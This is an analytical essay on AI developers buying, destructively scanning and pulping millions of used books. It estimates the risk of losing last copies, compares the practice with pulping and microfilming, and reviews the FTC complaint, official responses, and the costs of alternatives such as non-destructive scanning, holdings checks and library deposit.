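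Lavoie and Schonfeld tried to estimate how many titles are missing from libraries by comparing the WorldCat library catalogue with old estimates of world book production. One estimate put the total up to 1911 at about 10.4 million titles. WorldCat had 4.6 million from that period, so as many as 5.8 million, or 56 percent, could have been missing from the libraries it covers. For 1912 to 1940, the same method gives about 44 percent. They call this extremely rough, partly because the catalogue leaves out many libraries outside North America. They found no reliable production figures for the later 20th century, so there is no comparable estimate for the years that interest the buyers most.

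The calculation itself is simple. Suppose that buyers destroy one copy each of 3 million titles. The number of texts lost is 3 million multiplied by the share of those titles with no other copy anywhere:

- 0.01 percent: 300 texts
- 0.1 percent: 3,000 texts
- 1 percent: 30,000 texts

The result varies a hundredfold depending only on a share that nobody knows. General experience with post-1970 books suggests the share is small. But small dealers seem to get the orders that the giant resellers can't fill, so the titles they sell this way are probably scarcer than the average used book.

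The figure of 3 million is also a guess, and some of the books may survive. According to Desneuf, Zoom Books told the German newspaper Taz that it neither digitises nor destroys books and couldn't share information about its customers.

Losses could be higher if several developers each need their own copy of a title. A local history with three copies on sale and none in a library would survive if one developer bought a copy, but not if three did. Losses could also be higher because library catalogues can list books that are missing. If 30,000 of the titles have exactly one other copy, in a library, and 12 percent of those copies are missing from the shelves, 3,600 texts would disappear while still being listed in the catalogue.

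Replacing the guess with a measurement would require knowing which titles were cut up. Anthropic has a catalogue of its scans, and the marketplaces have records of the orders they handled, so Goldin, a librarian, slightly overstates the problem in writing that no record shows which titles the companies took. But outsiders have only what dealers remember or choose to publish, and dealers naturally mention the strangest titles.

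An auditor could estimate how many texts have been lost from a random sample, without a full list. If the auditor drew 3,000 titles at random from a buyer's records and found another copy of every one, the share with no other copy would very likely be below 0.1 percent, because a share that high would produce at least one failed search about 95 percent of the time. For 3 million titles, that would mean fewer than 3,000 lost texts. The auditor would still need to check any title that failed the search by hand, because copies in private homes appear in no catalogue.

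The only long list that has reached reporters is 2077AI's spreadsheet. According to NL Times, it includes *Laser Shock Peening of Advanced Ceramics*, from 2018, and *Barrett's Traditional Fairy Tales*, a 2021 study of Irish folklore. University libraries buy books like these and the publishers normally keep the files, so few of the texts are likely to be at risk of being lost. But the list isn't a random sample of what buyers cut up, so it is poor evidence of the risk to books on subjects such as Catalan politics or the history of a Swiss valley.

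No dealer, librarian or reporter seems to have documented a case in which an AI company destroyed the last known copy of a text. This is some evidence against the most dramatic stories, which have circulated widely enough that somebody would probably have checked them. It is weaker evidence that no such loss has occurred, because a dealer who sold the last copy of a forgotten book would probably not know it was the last, and people who had never heard of the book would not notice it was gone.

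### The comparison with routine pulping

People who think the alarm is excessive point out that publishers have always destroyed unsold books. WNYC Studios' *Books That Die* quotes a New York Times article from 1902 about dealers who packed unsold stock into bales of 500 to 1,500 pounds. Today bookshops in many countries can return unsold copies for credit, and publishers then resell or pulp them.

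The book trade pulps large numbers of books. The International Publishers Association's *Are book returns essential to the book business* reports that about 2 million books a year are pulped in the Netherlands, even though Dutch shops return only 5 or 6 percent of their stock. For France, Fill (2023), a federation of regional book organisations, cites the French publishers' association's figure of about 29,800 tonnes a year, all of it recycled. At 200 to 500 grams a book, that is 60 million to 149 million copies. Headlines about research by the French group Le Basic put the total at 142 million, or one book in four. That would match the tonnage if the average pulped book weighed about 210 grams, like a thin paperback. On these figures, 3 million books is 2 to 5 percent of what France alone pulps in a year.

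Some figures used in this argument do not measure how many books are lost for good. For example, Digital Printer reports that British shops once returned 61 million books a year, but publishers can put returned books back on sale.

The comparison with publishers pulping unsold books is a good argument against the idea that destroying any book is an outrage, but it is much less useful for judging whether texts are being lost. A publisher that pulps 5,000 unsold copies of a recent novel still has the file, and the copies that sold are in homes and libraries. Three million pulped books might represent only a few thousand titles, nearly all recent. By contrast, the AI companies' bulk orders reportedly take one copy each of a vast number of older titles, whose other copies have had decades to disappear. Still, taking a single copy of each title is about the least harmful way to destroy 3 million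 books, except where that copy was the last.

Library discards may be a closer comparison, since libraries also get rid of old books one copy at a time. A librarian can search WorldCat for other copies before discarding a book, although WorldCat is unreliable. A developer could do the same search with the ISBNs it uses to order books, and this would cost very little compared with buying and scanning them. No company has said publicly that it does this.

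### Words in a private file

The other common reply is that destructive scanning preserves the words. For Reading Addicts notes that libraries have used it for decades to rescue fragile texts. Several dealers said they would otherwise have thrown away much of their stock. Scanning a pamphlet from that stock gives its text a better chance of surviving, because the company keeps a complete set of page images.

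This reply addresses survival, but the public also needs access. Desneuf contrasts the companies' private files with the Internet Archive, the French national library's Gallica site and Project Gutenberg, which scan or transcribe books so that people can read them. Anthropic's legal position depended partly on keeping its scans private, so it has a strong reason not to open them even to scholars. Copyright makes the wait long, since an American book from 1975 generally won't enter the public domain in the United States until 2071.

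A chatbot also does not give the public access to the books it was trained on. A model may have picked up some facts from a history of St Mary's College, but developers try to prevent their models from reproducing long passages, and readers cannot check an answer against a page that only the company can see. Goldin's main argument is that if the only surviving copy is in a closed system, readers have to trust whatever summary they get. That is correct, but only for titles with no copy elsewhere, so a private scan has almost no effect on access to a textbook held in 200 libraries.

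A private file can also disappear if the company holding it goes bankrupt, changes its plans or loses a lawsuit. Goldin notes that Anthropic's settlement over pirated books requires the company to delete the pirated files. Most of those books survive elsewhere, so the deletion probably harms no reader. If a court ordered a company to delete its scans of books it had pulped, some of those scans might be the last copies of their texts.

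Scanning preserves the words only in a limited sense. It probably lowers the chance that a text disappears completely, but readers don't benefit until someone outside the company can open the file.

### The microfilm dispute

Libraries had a similar argument a generation ago. In the 20th century, American libraries photographed newspapers and deteriorating books onto microfilm, often cutting off the bindings so the pages would lie flat, and many then threw the paper away. A federal programme that began in the late 1980s aimed to film 3 million brittle volumes in 20 years, the same number of books as in the dealer's estimate.

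In *Double Fold* (2001), the novelist Nicholson Baker attacked libraries for microfilming books and newspapers and then discarding the originals. The title refers to a test in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth until it breaks. Baker thought the test exaggerated the danger, because a page that fails it may still be readable if nobody folds it. He estimated that libraries had discarded nearly a million books. He complained that the film was often blurred or incomplete, and that black-and-white film lost the colour of illustrations in newspapers such as the New York World. When the British Library disposed of its American newspapers in 1999, Baker used his savings to buy thousands of bound volumes, which later went to Duke University.

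Librarians and archivists objected that Baker had ignored the limits of money and space. The archivist Richard Cox replied in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002) that no institution can keep every original, and that choosing what to keep is a central part of the job. Microfilm also made newspapers available in towns that had never had a bound set. The Vanderbilt study includes a good example of the benefits. WorldCat listed only one printed edition of Augusta von Wallenrodt's novel *Das Mädchen Wunderhold*, from 1810, and Vanderbilt had the only listed copy. But several libraries had the novel on microfiche, so Connaway and colleagues considered the text safe.

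Baker's case against the libraries was in some ways stronger than the case against the AI companies. Libraries were discarding long runs of newspapers that few other institutions had kept, often assuming that somebody else still had the paper copies. The companies are mostly buying ordinary books, and scans of loose modern pages should be better than microfilm of bound newspapers. But the companies may be repeating the libraries' mistake about other copies, since every buyer and dealer can reasonably assume that a book from 1985 exists somewhere else.

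The libraries also made their film for readers, and their catalogues recorded what they had filmed. Baker could view a reel, compare it with surviving paper and show what was missing, so people could argue about whether the copies were good enough. He also recommended that publicly funded libraries publish lists of what they discard. Nobody outside Anthropic or Amazon can make the same comparison with their scans. If a scanned local history were missing a page, someone inside the company would have to look for the gap to find it, and by then the paper would be gone.

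## Remedies proposed to regulators and companies

On 21 August 2026, more than a dozen American civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, to investigate AI companies for buying, scanning and destroying books. The groups included the Consumer Federation of America and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026). In their letter, published by Demand Progress Education Fund (2026), the groups call the practice "hoard-and-destroy".

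### The competition complaint

The groups' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human writing from before generative AI is valuable for training, and nobody can make any more of it.
2. Some of it exists only on paper, especially in foreign, small-press and out-of-print books.
3. A company that buys such a book, scans it and pulps it takes the text off the market and keeps the scan to itself.
4. Rivals then have to pay more to find another copy or do without. Competition lawyers call this input foreclosure, which means denying rivals something they need to make their own product.
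5. Judge Alsup's fair-use ruling doesn't settle the matter, because fair use is a defence to a copyright claim and he had no competition claim before him.

The groups want the FTC to find out how large the practice is and how often the destroyed copies were among the last, and to decide whether the practice is an unfair method of competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act. They don't ask for limits on how companies train models. They suggest using Section 6(b), which lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In their letter, the groups concede that outsiders can't tell how often the companies destroy last copies, and call this "the crux of our request".

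The case for a study is much stronger than the theory of harm. A company that wanted to keep books from its rivals would buy every copy of a title it could find, but dealers describe buyers who take one copy and leave the rest on sale. Tischer also described the choice of books in the German orders as apparently random, which doesn't suggest that anyone was targeting scarce titles.

The theory works better for a title with only a few copies left. If three copies are on sale and four developers each want one, the last developer gets nothing, though the first three did nothing to exclude it beyond buying one book each. Competition law mostly deals with the conduct of a single powerful company or an agreement between several, so it would be hard to prosecute companies for a shortage that builds up this way.

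Rivals would also have to need the books. Three million books would make up only 1 to 2 percent of DeepSeek V4's training text, and a start-up's general test scores would barely change if it missed a few thousand scarce titles. A developer building a model for a small language or a specialist subject could suffer more, and the letter would have been more persuasive if it had focused on such cases.

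A start-up can't use a book locked in a competitor's warehouse any more than one that has been pulped, so a ban on pulping would help competition only if developers also resold the books or shared the scans. Either step would weaken the argument Alsup accepted, that a private file had simply replaced a paper copy. American copyright law, at least as Alsup read it, therefore gives developers a reason to destroy the books and keep the scans private, which is what the competition complaint objects to.

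*AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (Nicastro, 2026) replied to the letter a week later, arguing that publishers can print more copies, that out-of-print books often remain abundant, and that developers have plenty of other training text. The last two points are sound for most titles. Reprinting doesn't help with the books that worry people most, because a publisher that has closed can't reprint them, and nobody else can lawfully do so without finding the copyright owner.

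Nicastro also found no evidence that AI companies had bid up book prices, though nobody seems to collect the figures that would show it. The price question matters because of *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), in which a sawmill accused a larger competitor of overpaying for logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court held that the sawmill had to show that the bidding made the competitor sell its own lumber at a loss, and that the competitor was likely to recover the loss later. That test would be very hard to meet with used books bought at the asking price. Section 5 covers somewhat more conduct than the statute in that case, so the FTC could try a theory that a private rival could not.

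Some of the letter's evidence is weak. It says books from before generative AI "command a premium" because they contain no AI text, but dealers mostly describe buyers paying the listed price for stock nobody else wanted. The letter also says intermediaries now broker bulk orders for AI companies. Common Dreams connects that passage to ISBNdb's sales pages, which the firm had withdrawn three weeks earlier. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic found no bookseller with a record of an order from ISBNdb, according to Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*. Still, the London dealer's forwarding agent cited a nondisclosure agreement, so the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on ISBNdb.

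### Official responses

As of early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have opened an investigation into the book purchases. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an inquiry into dangers to consumers and doesn't mention books. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency began the inquiry earlier in the year and would probably demand information from the companies within weeks. Those demands could have included questions about books, but nothing suggests that they did.

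The study the groups want has a precedent. In January 2024 the FTC used Section 6(b) to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their partnerships and investments involving AI developers and cloud providers. Its staff published a report a year later. For a study of book scanning, the FTC could send orders to two of the same companies, which would mostly have to export a catalogue they already keep. The agency generally can't publish trade secrets, but it could publish aggregate figures, such as the share of scanned titles that no library lists.

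Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said that companies like Anthropic want to "destroy as much purely human-created work as they can" (Dunavin, 2026, *Murphy says AI companies are destroying rare books*). The court papers don't support this. Anthropic wanted the text, and cutting up the books was the cheap way to get it. Murphy's criticism doesn't seem to have led to a bill.

European institutions have considered AI and copyright more generally. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* led to a resolution on 10 March 2026, seven weeks before the first orders reached German dealers. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) points out that such resolutions don't oblige the European Commission to act. The Commission's reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), doesn't mention the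 purchase of printed books. It says the Commission is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, including the exception for text and data mining. That review would be the obvious place to consider such purchases.

The Commission is also finishing a study of a possible registry where rights holders could refuse the use of their work. Software would recognise a protected work from its content instead of looking for a notice on a website. This could matter for older print, because a book from 1985 carries no opt-out notice. A developer could check a scan against the registry before training on it, although the book might already have been cut apart for scanning.

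On 30 July, Leónard Geonov, a member of the public, posted *Stop Destroying Books for AI data* (2026) on the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, where it had drawn 1,263 views and three votes by the autumn. The forum is only a place to look for support. A formal initiative needs organisers in seven EU countries and a million signatures within a year, and the Commission can still decline to act. Geonov says the purchases break European law but doesn't name a law that forbids companies to cut up books they own. Geonov makes a better point about equipment, naming a machine that can scan a book without damaging it.

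Care2's petition *AI Companies Are Buying Up Rare, Antique Books* has attracted far more support, with at least 27,869 signatures. It asks OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to promise never to destroy physical books again. It leaves out Amazon, even though the evidence against Amazon is much stronger than any against OpenAI or Meta. No company seems to have made such a promise. Anthropic told Tom's Guide only that it doesn't buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books (*Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*).

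### The cost of keeping books whole

Geonov's machine, the ScanRobot 2.0 MDS, holds a book partly open and turns the pages automatically. Its Austrian maker, Treventus, advertises a top speed of about 2,500 pages an hour. A fast document scanner can process about 6,000 loose pages an hour. The slowest common method uses an overhead scanner, whose cameras photograph an open book while a person turns the pages.

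Anthropic and Amazon haven't published what they pay per scan, so the table below is an estimate for 300-page books. It assumes that:

- a person turning pages manages 600 an hour;
- cutting and handling take two minutes a book, and positioning a bound book takes three;
- an operator costs $30 an hour;
- a document scanner costs $50,000, a robot $150,000 and an overhead scanner $20,000, spread over three years of two shifts every weekday.

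| Method | Minutes per book | Cost per book | Cost for a million books | Machines needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut pages, document scanner | 5 | $2.70 | $2.7 million | 12 |
| Bound book, robot | 10 | $7 | $7 million | 40 |
| Bound book, pages turned by hand | 33 | $17 | $17 million | 130 |

The robot's cost is the least certain. Scanning a book costs about $12 if the robot averages half its top speed, and less than $5 if one operator can run two robots at full speed. The estimate for manual scanning may be too low, since the Internet Archive has long quoted about 10 cents a page, or $30 for a book of this length, though that price also covers checking and processing the images.

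On these assumptions, scanning a book without destroying it costs about $4 more than destructive scanning. For two million books, the upper end of Anthropic's scanning proposal, the extra cost would be about $9 million. Anthropic could have afforded this, since it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated downloads. Time may have been the greater obstacle, because a developer would need more than three times as many machines to keep the same schedule.

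Scanning books without cutting them may also reduce image quality. Tom's Guide doesn't discuss this, but AI Central's *Why Anthropic Burned the Books* claims that cut pages can be scanned at 1,200 dots per inch instead of 300. The writer is connected with a bindery that cuts up rare books to reprint them, so this is not a neutral source. Flat pages give cleaner images, but 300 dots per inch is normally enough for software to recognise ordinary print. The bindery says it rebinds the books it cuts, so cut books don't have to be thrown away, but rebinding by hand would cost more than most used books are worth.

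A developer that kept its books whole would have to store them. The economist Paul Courant and the librarian Matthew Nielsen estimated in 2010 that a high-density library warehouse costs 86 cents per book per year, or $860,000 a year for a million books. If the developer instead resold a fifth of those books for $5 each after expenses, it would recover $1 million, about a quarter of the extra cost of robotic scanning. Resale would also make copies available again to rivals and readers, but the developer would need a new legal justification for keeping the scans. Donation would raise the same legal problem, and libraries often refuse gifts because cataloguing and shelving a book can cost more than buying a used copy.

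### Library partnerships and licences

Borrowing books from a library could be cheaper than buying and cutting them. A developer that pays $10 for a used book and $2.70 to scan it spends $12.70 per title. A robotic scan of a borrowed copy costs about $7, plus perhaps a few dollars to fetch and reshelve the book. The library gets its book back and can ask for a copy of the scan, as Google's partner libraries did.

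Harvard's release of nearly a million volumes is the best-known recent example of a library supplying text for training. Google had scanned the books years earlier, and Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the Harvard project that prepared the text. But Harvard released only books it judged to be out of copyright, which excludes nearly everything with an ISBN. A library that owns a 1985 textbook doesn't own its copyright, and a developer that borrowed and scanned the book couldn't say the file had replaced a copy it had bought. The developer would have to argue that training itself is fair use and rely on the Google ruling. Libraries also can't freely share the scans they already have, because their contracts with Google restrict it.

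Norway got rights holders to agree to research use of their books. The agreement depended on a national library with almost every book in Norwegian and on organisations that could represent most authors and publishers. A similar agreement would be much harder to arrange in the United States, and a commercial developer would probably have to pay.

Licences from publishers avoid scanning, and usually recognition errors, because the publisher can send its own files, but they are much more expensive. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to an AI company, half of the $5,000 fee per title. At that price, a million books would cost $5 billion, about 400 times as much as buying used copies and cutting them up. Publishers might accept far less for an old manual than for a book they still sell, but even $50 a title would be about four times the cost of buying and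 cutting up a used copy.

Many obscure titles have no copyright owner who can be found and asked for permission. Several Nordic countries address this with extended collective licensing, in which a society that represents many authors can also license works by authors who never joined, unless they object. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows other member countries to adopt such schemes. The European Commission says it will explore new measures to make licensing for AI easier, but it hasn't proposed a price or a system for old books.

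### Title lists, holdings checks and deposit

A public list of scanned titles would cost almost nothing, since Anthropic already has a catalogue and Amazon's workers scan every barcode. Companies seem legally free to publish one, but no law clearly requires it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission, the summary should list large public datasets and the top 10 percent of web domains from which the developer collected text. Developers need only describe private datasets, and the rules allow for trade secrets. A developer could therefore probably comply without naming the books it had cut up.

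Companies probably have more to fear from lawsuits than from competitors if they publish a list of the books they destroyed, though they could cite competition as a reason to refuse. Anthropic's wish for "all the books in the world" is already public. Other judges may disagree with Alsup's ruling that scanning purchased books was fair use, and authors could use a list to decide whether to sue. A developer could instead give the list in confidence to a national library or an auditor. Either could estimate how many last copies were destroyed, though authors and dealers couldn't check individual titles themselves.

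Checking library holdings before cutting would protect the books better, because it could save a copy while it still exists. Software could search by ISBN and set aside any title with too few listed copies. Suppose it sets aside 1 percent of a million books and a person spends 15 minutes on each. That work would take 2,500 hours and cost $75,000. Scanning those 10,000 books with robots would add about $40,000, and storing them would cost $8,600 a year. The first year would cost about $125,000, or 12 to 13 cents for each of the million books, plus the price of access to the catalogues.

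The main legal obstacle is access to library catalogue data. OCLC controls WorldCat, the largest shared library catalogue, and sued the pirate-library site Anna's Archive in 2024 for copying it. A developer would need a contract with OCLC to search WorldCat on this scale. For German books, it could start with the German National Library, which gives away its catalogue data. Since catalogues list some books that have gone missing, a cautious developer would cut a book only if at least three libraries listed it. It would also have to defend keeping both the scan and the paper copy of each book it spared, but these books would be a small part of its collection.

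Unlike a holdings check, depositing the scans with libraries would address the loss of public access. At 100 kilobytes a page, a million 300-page books take up 30 terabytes, and storing three copies would cost roughly $27,000 a year at $25 per terabyte per month. Staff to check and catalogue the files would cost far more.

Copyright is a more serious obstacle to depositing scans in libraries than to the other proposals. Giving a library a file means making another copy, and Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because they stayed inside the company. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed libraries to use scans for searching and to give them to readers with print disabilities. The court didn't decide whether keeping scans purely for preservation was fair use. A library could agree to keep the files closed until copyright expired or the owner gave permission,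 which would reduce the harm to authors but wouldn't make the deposit clearly lawful. Congress could remove the doubt by writing an exception for such deposits. Developers could already give libraries scans of books that are out of copyright.
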